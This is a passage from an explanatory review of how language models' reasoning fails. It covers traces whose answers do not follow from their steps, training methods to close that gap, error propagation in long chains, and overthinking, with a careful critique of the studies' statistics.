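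The results are similar for the 484 wrong answers. In 199 (41%), the answer followed from the trace, but the trace contained an unsupported step. Another 153 (32%) had both an unsupported step and a global fault, and 132 (27%) were gap cases. The remaining 13 gap cases had correct answers that their traces did not properly establish, so a benchmark would have counted them as successes.

The gap appeared for every model on every benchmark, but its rate varied widely. As measured by the judge model that Chu and colleagues used for their later experiments, it ranged from 0.4% of responses for Qwen3-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 11.0% for Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue. A low rate can mean that few traces were locally sound, because only those traces can have the gap. Ministral-3-8B had a gap rate of 5.5% on MuSiQue, but only 30.2% of its traces there were locally sound, so about 18% of its locally sound traces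 had the gap.

### Why checking claims against the evidence misses it

Many automatic checkers look for invented facts by comparing a response with its source passages. Chu and colleagues compared three of these, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, with two judges that were not given the passages. One, the alignment judge, received the question and the trace. The other, the closure judge, tested whether the trace implied the submitted answer.

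For a fair comparison, they set each checker's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses, those that were both locally sound and globally sufficient:

| Checker | What it compares | Gap cases caught | Locally unsound responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Evidence with trace and answer | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | Evidence with trace and answer | 9.7% | 39.5% |
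| AlignScore | Evidence with trace | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | Question with trace | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | Trace with answer | 42.8% | 13.7% |

AlignScore cannot directly detect a mismatched answer because it scores only the steps. RAGAS and VeriScore include the answer, but they report the share of claims that the evidence supports, so one wrong answer lowers the score only a little when several steps are true. In the *Moonstruck* response, five supported steps and one unsupported answer would score about 0.83. Reliable responses averaged 0.92 on RAGAS, but many scored low enough that a threshold strict enough to catch 0.83 would flag too many of them. RAGAS and VeriScore also missed about nine in ten path deviations, in which the response answers the wrong question but every claim, including the answer, may be true.

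The two judges caught different types of gap cases. The alignment judge found 66.7% of the path deviations but only 17.4% of the decoupled answers. The closure judge found 13.7% of the path deviations and 56.5% of the decoupled answers. Each missed more than half of all gap cases. At this threshold, the closure judge caught 62 gap cases but wrongly flagged up to 95 reliable responses, so it would be more useful for choosing responses to review than for rejecting them automatically.

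*TrAC* (2026) describes another way to find decoupled answers. The method adds "The final answer is" to the finished trace, has the model answer again, and compares the new answer with the original. In the paper's made-up example, the trace supports x = 10, but the model first returned 8, a value from an intermediate step. The second answer is 10, and the disagreement is evidence that the first was wrong.

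### Training models to close the gap

Chu and colleagues also developed a training method called E-Closure. It starts with a question, its evidence and a correct response, and creates two variations. In one example, the question is which country a book's author was born in, and the evidence is that the author, Ada, was born in Paris, France. The first variation changes the birthplace in the evidence to Berlin, Germany. The second keeps the evidence but changes the question to which city Ada was born in.

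The model learns to produce the right response in all three situations. It also learns from three kinds of comparison:

- Evidence to step: if the evidence gives Berlin, the model should prefer the step that gives Berlin, and if the evidence gives Paris, it should prefer the step that gives Paris.
- Question to trace: it should prefer the trace that looks for the country or the city, depending on which the question asks for.
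- Trace to answer: if the trace places Ada's birth in Berlin, it should prefer the answer "Germany", and if the trace gives Paris, it should prefer "France".

Each comparison runs in both directions, which makes six. For each one, the method calculates a margin, Δ:

Δ = (average log-probability of the matching text) − (average log-probability of the mismatched text)

The averages are per token, so a longer text has no built-in disadvantage. The training objective adds a penalty that grows as Δ falls further below 0.5. A model that favours the same text whatever the input cannot satisfy both directions.

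The third comparison keeps the original evidence in the prompt, so the model learns to answer "Germany" after a trace that gives Berlin even though the passages still give Paris. This strengthens the link between trace and answer, but it should also make the answer follow the trace even when it contains a mistake.

The researchers compared E-Closure with the untuned models and three other training methods. All the figures below are averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

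| Training | Correct answers | Locally sound | Globally sufficient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% | 5.4% |
| Correct responses | 87.8% | 92.6% | 85.5% | 10.7% |
| Correct responses with both variations | 88.7% | 93.5% | 86.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, with preferences over whole responses | 90.5% | 92.9% | 84.9% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 6.2% |

The three other methods made the models more accurate and their steps more reliable, but roughly doubled the gap. Some increase was likely because more traces were locally sound and could therefore show the gap. That does not explain all of the rise, because the share of locally sound traces with the gap also grew, from about 7% before training to 11% to 12% after training with these methods. With E-Closure, the share was 6.5%.

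E-Closure made many more traces locally sound without the large increase in the gap rate that came with the other methods, but it did not reduce the rate below that of the untuned models. Most of the remaining cases were on MuSiQue, where the gap rate rose for all three models, from 5.5–11.0% before training to 12.2–18.6% after.

Tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that the question-to-trace comparison contributed most. Removing it raised the gap rate from 6.4% to 10.4%. Removing the other two, one at a time, raised the rate to 7.0% and 7.8%, increases small enough to be due to chance. After full training, only 0.5% of this model's responses had a decoupled answer, while 3.7% had incomplete reasoning. Incomplete reasoning had been the rarest type in the original study of all three models.

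These results rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which both built the training data and judged the responses. On the original 2,598 responses, it found 126 of the 145 gap cases labelled by humans and flagged 11 that they had not, so it was a reasonable substitute for the annotators. In a human review of 360 responses from the trained models, GPT-5.6 Sol had missed 14 of the 35 that were locally unsound, which suggests that the soundness figures are somewhat too high. The reviewers found the gap in 5 of 90 E-Closure responses and in 7 to 11 of 90 for each of the other methods. This agrees with the main result, but the counts are too small to confirm the size of the difference.

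### Larger models, missing evidence and longer traces

Chu and colleagues tested three models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. All three are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Qwen3-32B usually had a lower gap rate than the two smaller models, but a comparison of three models from two families can't establish how the rate changes with size.

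The models also received all the evidence they needed, so the study does not measure what happens when a model has to find the evidence or recognise that it is missing, as it may in ordinary use. Because of the screening, the rates apply only to questions with one clearly supported answer.

Chu and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of the two Qwen models and limited every response to 1,024 tokens. They left out questions on which any model reached the limit without answering. The traces were therefore short, numbered lists, unlike the long traces of reasoning models. A long trace gives a model more chances to lose its target or its answer, but also to detect the mistake, so the rate could be higher or lower for reasoning models.

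Some evidence suggests that a model's answer can also fail to reflect its reasoning in longer traces. In 55 of the 697 incorrect counting traces that Dai and Fan read, the model computed a number that never appeared in its visible output. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, tested Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode both on and off. After the model answered a question, they challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence, with messages such as "Are you sure?". In one case the model again concluded in its trace that C was correct, but changed its answer to D.

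On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first switched to a wrong answer with thinking on, the trace still supported the correct answer in about half of cases. With thinking off, the share was 13% to 15%. The difference is smaller as a share of all questions, because the model switched less often with thinking on. On the general-knowledge set, it switched to a wrong answer on 12.0% of questions with thinking on and 30.1% with it off, so switches that contradicted a correct trace affected roughly 6% of questions with thinking on and 4% with it off.

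Li and colleagues also tried replacing the submitted answer with one generated to match the trace's conclusion. This did more harm than good on the multiple-choice questions, because a trace written under pressure also contained the wrong option the challenger had suggested. Their labels record which answer a trace reached, not whether every step was sound, so some of these cases would fall outside Chu and colleagues' definition of the gap.

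## Where does the reasoning go wrong, and why is the error not corrected?

Most of the faulty traces in Chu and colleagues' study contained at least one unsupported step. A model can still reach the right answer after such a step by going back and correcting it. An explanation of this kind of failure therefore has to cover both how the error arose and why the model did not correct it.

### Multiplying the chances

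The simplest account assumes that each step in a chain of reasoning can fail independently. If each step is right with probability p, and the answer is right only when every step is, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 100 steps, a model that is right 99% of the time on each step succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes the same result in terms of the error rate per step, ε, as (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).

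*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level s, as ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of 50%, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

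The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model is right on 99.9% of steps in half of its problems and 98.1% in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 53% of 100-step chains, because the errors are concentrated in attempts that would have failed anyway.

Errors may also be concentrated at particular points in the text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into a few "key" ones, where the model can easily go wrong, and a majority that the context almost determines. This concentration makes a long chain much more likely to succeed if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length. If 10 tokens in 100 are key and each has a 10% error rate, the chain succeeds 35% of the time, close to the 37% that a uniform 1% error rate would give. With 20 key tokens in 1,000, it succeeds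 12% of the time, compared with 0.004% at the uniform rate.

The formula also assumes that a model never repairs a mistake. That assumption has aged worst.

### How an early error spreads

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early account of error propagation. It reports tests of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. The models did badly even on small cases. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%.

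To see where the work failed, Dziri and colleagues represented each solution as a graph in which every intermediate value depends on earlier ones. They then distinguished three kinds of error:

- A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs.
- A restoration error is a wrong calculation that nevertheless produces the correct value.

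In the tank problem, a model that subtracts 9 litres on the first day instead of 10 makes a local error and gets 91. If it then correctly takes 10% off 91, the result, 81.9, is a propagation error. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, which means that many wrong values came from correct calculations on wrong inputs. Restoration errors were also frequent in two of the three tasks. Even in multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers to one set of unfamiliar problems had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised answers.

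Dziri and colleagues' theoretical argument allows for some recovery. Let ε be the chance that a correct chain goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong one returns to the correct value. In a long chain, the probability of being right approaches at most c / (c + ε). If ε is 1%, this limit is zero when recovery is impossible, 50% when c is 1%, and 90% when c is 9%. They expected c to be far smaller than ε because they considered only lucky recoveries, in which a calculation on the wrong input happens to give the right output.

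Reasoning models do not depend on luck in this way, because their traces often include checks and revisions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that language models may correct their mistakes and that their accuracy per step is not constant. The 2023 results describe a real mechanism, but the prediction of rapid collapse depended on how often models recovered from errors, and that rate has since changed.

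Some later theory still predicts exponential decay. In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) argues that a model's ability to tell a correct conclusion from its negation shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes this shrinkage rather than deriving it from how models work. It also excludes backtracking, so it has little bearing on a model that goes back and checks.

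### Where the first error appears

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined where a reasoning trace first goes wrong. The study ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from two American mathematics competitions and split each trace into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid given the problem and the preceding segments, with some human checking. The paper defines a failure onset as an invalid segment that follows a valid one.

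More than 85% of the onsets fell within the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. After the onset, the model usually wrote many more plausible steps that were consistent with its mistake. This is a longer form of Dziri and colleagues' propagation error, and it suggests that errors survive partly because the later steps agree with the false one and so don't prompt the model to recheck it.

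The 85% figure measures position as a share of the whole trace, so it depends on how long the model continues after the error. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a trace of 40 segments, but only a fifth of the way through a trace of 100. Wrong traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because of the segments after the onset, so the same errors would look later if measured by the number of segments from the start. The researchers also counted a segment as invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer, so the study can't show how often the model fixed its mistakes.

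*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports an experiment in which errors inserted late in a reasoning chain damaged the answer significantly more than identical errors inserted early. This is compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues, who studied where a model's own uncorrected errors began rather than how the effect of an error depends on its position. A late error may do more damage because the model has less text left in which to correct it.

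Zhu and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty at each token. Before choosing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Average entropy rose sharply in the segments where failures began and was higher in invalid segments generally.

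A spike in entropy suggests that the model could have continued in several ways, some of which may be wrong. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that most tokens in a trace have almost no entropy, and that a few tokens marking transitions in the reasoning account for most of the total. Correct traces have transitions too, so a spike does not by itself indicate an error.

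### Trying a different continuation

If a failure results from one unlucky choice, the model should sometimes succeed when it chooses again. To test this, Zhu and colleagues cut each failed trace after the last valid segment before the onset. They had the model generate several new continuations from there, without any hint, and called the failure recoverable if at least one reached the correct answer.

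More than 20% of the failures were recoverable. In those cases the model could still solve the problem from that point, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. But the criterion is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. For most of the failures, no continuation worked. The model may have lacked some necessary knowledge, or it may already have chosen a hopeless approach in the earlier segments, even though those segments were valid.

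The researchers used these findings to design GUARD, which intervenes while a model is reasoning. When entropy at the start of a new segment is unusually high for that trace, GUARD generates three short continuations: one unprompted, one beginning "Wait," and one beginning "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. Near the length limit, it ends the reasoning if the model starts to hesitate again.

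GUARD raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.3% to 59.8% for a related 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed the rule for ending the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 53.0%. Branching at uncertain points therefore added less than two percentage points by itself, and most of the improvement depended on combining it with the stopping rule. This makes the results weaker support for the early-error account than the overall gains suggest.

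### Settled early or uncertain throughout

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures develop in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles on a path, and signs of uncertainty build up until the end.

They tried to distinguish committed failures from persistent uncertainty using token probabilities. For each pair of model and dataset, they trained a simple classifier to predict which answers would be wrong from entropy and four related measures. They gave the classifier the first 128 tokens of each trace, then progressively longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and finally the whole trace. They classed the pair as committed if an opening predicted failure better than the whole trace did, and as persistent uncertainty if the whole trace predicted it best.

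Of 23 combinations of model and task, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent. The models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tasks covered mathematics, science and programming. The same model could fall into different classes on different tasks. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was committed on competition mathematics and persistent on grade-school mathematics.

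Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. In all 14 committed combinations, an opening did better than the whole trace, and in 6 of the 9 persistent ones, no opening did. In the other three persistent combinations, the difference was too small to decide. The overall result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the same comparison to assign the classes. They classed a combination as committed only if an opening did better than the whole trace, so the 14 successes were close to guaranteed.

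The pooled advantage of the best opening was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval included zero in at least nine of the committed combinations. An early peak could also appear even if the model had not committed to anything, because many of the measures are averages and a long run of routine tokens could dilute an early warning.

*ERR+* (2026) also fits the idea of persistent uncertainty. It found that entropy usually fell more sharply over the course of correct mathematical traces than incorrect ones. In the paper's example, the model became more certain after an exploratory phase in the correct trace but stayed uncertain throughout the incorrect one. Averages over many traces could still hide some failures in which the model was confidently wrong.

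### What this means for majority voting

Whether a model's wrong answers vary or repeat matters for self-consistency, a common method that samples several answers to the same question and selects the most frequent one. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. If the remaining responses are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10% and the correct answer is selected. If they all give the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60%, and taking more samples makes it more likely to be selected. The agreement between responses could then be mistaken for evidence that the answer is correct.

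Thoria and colleagues expect committed failures to behave in the second way. They tested voting with three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, collecting 15 responses per question. For all three models, agreement among the responses predicted failure much better than the uncertainty measures did, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but the question set was so small that this gain could be due to chance.

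Agreement between repeated answers was useful even for Gemma4-31B, the one committed model in this test. It got 43 questions wrong when it answered once, while voting failed on 20 of 196. Many of its wrong answers evidently did not recur often enough to win the vote. An early warning in the token probabilities is not enough to establish that a model will repeat the same mistake, so the study's practical advice is modest. For Gemma4-31B, the researchers could skip repeated sampling on the 30% of questions where the model seemed most confident and still catch nearly all the failures. For the other two models, they could safely skip it on about 20%.

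### Errors that models recognise when they see them alone

A model might leave an error uncorrected because it does not recognize that the step is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested this directly in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* by asking models to write proofs in a very simple logical notation that lists the formulas each inference relies on. A program can check every inference, so identifying errors does not depend on a rater's opinion.

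The test used 300 problems. For each of the nine strongest models, the researchers took every proof that contained an invalid inference, selected one such step, and asked the same model whether the conclusion followed from the formulas it had cited. The models rejected all 928 of these steps and gave suitable counterexamples. They also rated the difficulty of each judgement from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard):

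| Model | Average difficulty rating | Faulty steps tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.15 | 160 |
| o3 | 1.20 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1.26 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.52 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.58 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.67 | 161 |
| Grok 4 | 1.71 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.73 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.74 | 58 |

In one proof, GPT-5.2 had established "A16 or A15" and concluded A15, an elementary mistake, since A16 alone might be true. In another proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". The neighbouring premise, "if not A4 then not A10", would have justified the step, so the model may have confused the two.

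Every correct answer in this test was "no", so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. The counterexamples largely remove this concern, because a valid inference has no counterexample. The result is good evidence that the models knew enough to spot these errors but did not apply that knowledge while writing.

It is less clear what stopped the models from catching these errors while writing the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that the demands of writing a long proof interfere with a model's judgement of individual steps. Asking about a single step also directs the model to check it, whereas nothing in the proof-writing task prompts a check at that point. A model that can't find a valid route may also write whatever step would get it to the required conclusion.

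Length alone probably does not explain the failures. In a separate task, models checked finished proofs that averaged 87 steps, and the strongest models did well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% overall and 88% on the proofs with a deliberate error, where it also had to locate the faulty step. Excluding one family of very long proofs, accuracy did not fall much with length.

The errors in the proof-writing data are also far from what the pⁿ formula predicts. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its proof lines, and its proofs averaged roughly 50 lines. If the errors were independent, about 63% of the proofs would have been free of logical errors, but about 81% were. The gap is much greater for Claude Opus 4.5, which made an estimated 1,659 logical errors, although only 91 of its 300 proofs contained any. Differences in length and difficulty, along with empty proofs, explain some of this,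 but the errors clearly came in clusters.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou summarise the inconsistency in an "epistemic stability index", on which 1 means that none of a model's proofs conflict with its separate judgements. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 0.62, and 58 of its 300 proofs (19%) contained a conflict. They interpret the score as a nearly 40% chance that a proof contains a conflict, but the index uses a logarithm that exaggerates small amounts of inconsistency, so its values are not probabilities.

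### A limit on keeping track

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) offers a different explanation for failures on problems where a model has to keep an exact record of something that changes. In the tank problem, the record is the current volume. In the paper's main test, it is the order of up to 16 items, which the model must rearrange into a target order by swapping adjacent items. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps needed to solve it.

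They propose that each step becomes riskier as the chain grows, because the model finds it harder to pick out the current state among everything it has already written. For GPT-4o, their fitted error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every further step. The table compares this with a constant error rate chosen to match GPT-4o's accuracy at depth 10:

| Depth | Observed accuracy | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
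|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| Over 50 | Under 10% | Under 29% | Under 10% |

The rising rate fits well partly because the researchers estimated it from these results, but a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected the constant rate. A mix of easy and hard problems can't explain the faster fall in accuracy, because it would make accuracy fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Across twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, accuracy dropped below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Guo and colleagues call the depth where this happens the deterministic horizon.

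They tried several interventions on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

- Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.
- Telling them the optimal number of swaps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points.
- Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised its accuracy by 0.9 points.
- Giving the models an exact solver raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

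Guo and colleagues argue that training on ideal solutions should have improved performance by at least 5 points if the cause were a preference for the wrong length of reasoning or difficult individual steps. They chose that threshold themselves, and the rival theory does not predict a specific gain. The training result also comes from one small model. The solver's success does not isolate the cause either, because the solver both finds the sequence of swaps and keeps track of the order, and a model could fail at either task.

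The proposed mechanism is uncertain too. In five open models, attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text, was higher when accuracy was lower. But both change with depth, so neither necessarily causes the other. The researchers estimate that the measured growth in attention entropy accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their model requires.

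### Telling the explanations apart

Longer chains should fail more often whether errors accumulate at a constant rate or keeping track becomes harder as the chain grows. Only in the second case would step 40 be riskier than step 5 when every earlier step is correct. Guo and colleagues did not directly measure how risk changes along a correct chain, but inferred their error rates from final accuracy at each depth. Their deeper puzzles may also have required harder choices at each step.

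A better test would give the model the sequence of swaps, so that it only has to apply them, and record its error rate at each position among traces with no earlier mistake. The researchers could then stop some of the traces partway, put the correct current order into a fresh prompt without the earlier text, and let the model continue. If the model has a tracking limit, its error rate should fall back to its starting level after the restart, whereas if the error rate is constant, the restart should make no difference.

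## Does longer reasoning make answers worse, and why do some attempts never finish?

Longer reasoning makes answers worse overall if the model replaces right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrects its mistakes.

Researchers use "overthinking" for several different outcomes. Three of them could arise in the tank problem, where the right answer is 86 litres:

- Wasted text: the model reaches 86, checks it four more times and submits 86. The extra text costs time and money, but the answer is right.
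- Harmful overthinking: the model reaches 86, continues, and submits 85.
- Runaway generation: the model repeats itself or keeps searching until it reaches its length limit, and submits nothing usable.

### Overthinking as wasted text

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave an early and influential account of overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which first appeared in December 2024, three months after o1-preview was released. They noticed that reasoning models often solved a problem and then solved it again. They counted two to four complete solutions in 76–80% of responses by QwQ-32B-Preview and in 59–63% of those by DeepSeek-R1. One response contained 13. The models tended to write more solutions for easier problems.

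They criticized the repeated solutions as wasteful because these added little to accuracy and rarely offered a new approach. Later studies did not always use "overthinking" in this sense. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), which examines simple questions, starts from a definition based on output length. Under such a definition, a long right answer and a long wrong one can count as equally overthought, so rates based on it don't show whether the extra text did any harm.

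### Hard problems have long traces

Wrong answers usually come with longer traces. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models used 225% more tokens in incorrect responses than in correct ones on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Problem difficulty may explain both the length and the errors, because the same study found that traces grew longer as problems became more difficult, and models also make more errors on difficult problems.

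This is enough to produce a strong correlation even if length has no effect at all. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones right, however much it writes, but it usually writes more on the hard ones:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 72 of 80 right | 8 of 20 right | 80% |
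| Long traces | 18 of 20 right | 32 of 80 right | 50% |

Long traces appear to be 30 percentage points worse, although shortening them would not change a single answer.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this difficulty, but the error may still have come before the extra length. A model that makes a mistake may run into contradictions and write more while trying to resolve them. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the length of the reasoning directly or examine individual traces.

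### Accuracy by natural length

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, provide an example of the weakest kind of evidence along with something better. They first let a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 stop when it chose to, on problems from AIME and from MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5:

| Length of trace | Samples | Accuracy |
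|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9% |
| 4,000–8,000 | 159 | 58.5% |
| 8,000–12,000 | 198 | 51.0% |
| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% |

The researchers attribute this pattern partly to difficulty. Of the traces longer than 8,000 tokens, 78% came from problems at Level 4 or 5. They also report that 71% of these long traces contained a phrase such as "wait" or "actually", and that accuracy was 12% lower when one appeared. Difficulty could also explain that gap, because a model probably produces these phrases more often on problems it can't solve.

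The overall accuracy, which works out at 55%, also seems oddly low. It is about the same as the model's best score on the AIME problems alone, yet AIME supplied only 60 problems and MATH-500 has 500, so most of the 560 samples should be from MATH-500, the easier set.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

In their main experiment, Zhou, Ling and colleagues set the reasoning length themselves. If the model was about to stop before reaching a chosen token budget, they added "Wait" to its trace to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they ended the reasoning and made it answer. They tested every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500, on the same problems, so problem difficulty could not explain a difference between budgets.

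The table shows accuracy on AIME for this model and for s1-32B, another open model of the same size:

| Budget in tokens | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Both models improved by more than 20 points before declining by one or two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. On MATH-500, the best token budget ranged from about 1,000 for Level 1 problems to 7,500 for Level 5.

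The late decline on AIME is 0.9 points on 60 problems, or about half a problem, which is too small to support much of a conclusion. The researchers describe taking one deterministic answer per problem, but the smallest possible change would then be 1.7 points, so the figure can't come from a single run of that kind.

Their counts of changed answers are even harder to interpret. At budgets of 7,000 tokens and above, they report more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, with a ratio of 7.55 to 1 at 16,000. They describe each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. Such a count can only fall as the starting budget rises, but the right-to-wrong count increases from 31 to 83. The table also lists 94 changes starting from 16,000 tokens, although the range ends there.

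Adding "Wait" to a finished argument lengthens it but also suggests that something is wrong with it, so any harm may come from the prompt to doubt rather than the extra reasoning. To address this, the researchers compared forced traces with naturally long ones and found a similar decline in accuracy. But the natural traces of different lengths came from different problems, which brings back the original confound. The researchers acknowledge that controlled interventions are needed to establish what causes the lost answers.

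### Checking the answer at every point in a trace

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for right answers that a model reached and then lost. They let the model write a full reasoning trace, then made partial traces by cutting it off at each line break. To each partial trace they added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer, which the model then completed. This gave them the model's answer at each break and at the start, before any reasoning.

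When a trace reached the right answer and also ended with it, the researchers classed everything after the first right answer as verbose overthinking, meaning wasted text. They called it harmful overthinking when the trace reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. Because the comparison is within a single trace, differences in difficulty between problems cannot cause the effect.

Most of their experiments used questions with images, where the harmful rate ranged from 3.9% to more than 20% of questions. They also tested two models on text alone:

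| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On AIME 2025, Qwen3 produced the right answer at some point in about four-fifths of the problems it eventually got wrong. Much of its text was also unnecessary, since its traces averaged 372.5 steps and the first right answer appeared after an average of 29.9 steps.

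These rates probably overstate how often a model solves a problem and then spoils the solution, because a right answer partway through may be a guess. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed independently at ten points in a trace would be right at least once 94% of the time. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps. Lucky guesses matter less on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Even there, a model that is considering several candidates could give the right one when interrupted, before it has a good reason to prefer it.

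Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more harmful cases on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but they found fewer (a rate of 0.11, compared with 0.24). This counts against blind guessing as the whole explanation. However, the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and trace length, and a longer trace offers more chances to be right by accident. In a check on one model and one benchmark, the point where the right answer first appeared was fairly stable when they changed the random seed or the wording of the interruption, which is also some evidence against luck.

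The harmful rate is also one-sided because it counts right answers that the model lost but not wrong answers that it later corrected, so it can't show whether people should stop models sooner. The column "right at some point" shows the accuracy a person would get by stopping each trace at the best moment, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

A stopping rule that didn't use that knowledge was less accurate than the full traces. Ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps made traces about half as long, but lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring only two unchanged steps shortened traces by 70% and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. On these questions, then, extra reasoning corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, but added a lot of text.

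The researchers also report that early stopping with the five-step rule increased harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. This result is doubtful because, by their definitions, accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of traces that were right at some point. Cutting a trace short cannot increase that share, but in their figures it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

They also used a judge model to identify what had gone wrong in 4,842 harmful cases from the questions with images. The usual causes were misreading the image and faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark. In one case, a model was asked which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the right answer, krill, and then changed it to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. This is a logical error in Caldarella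 and colleagues' scheme, but it also resembles the decoupled answers that Chu and colleagues found in short traces.

### Questions on which more reasoning does harm

The harm from longer reasoning is easier to see on questions that need almost no reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked for the number of fruits, which was always two.

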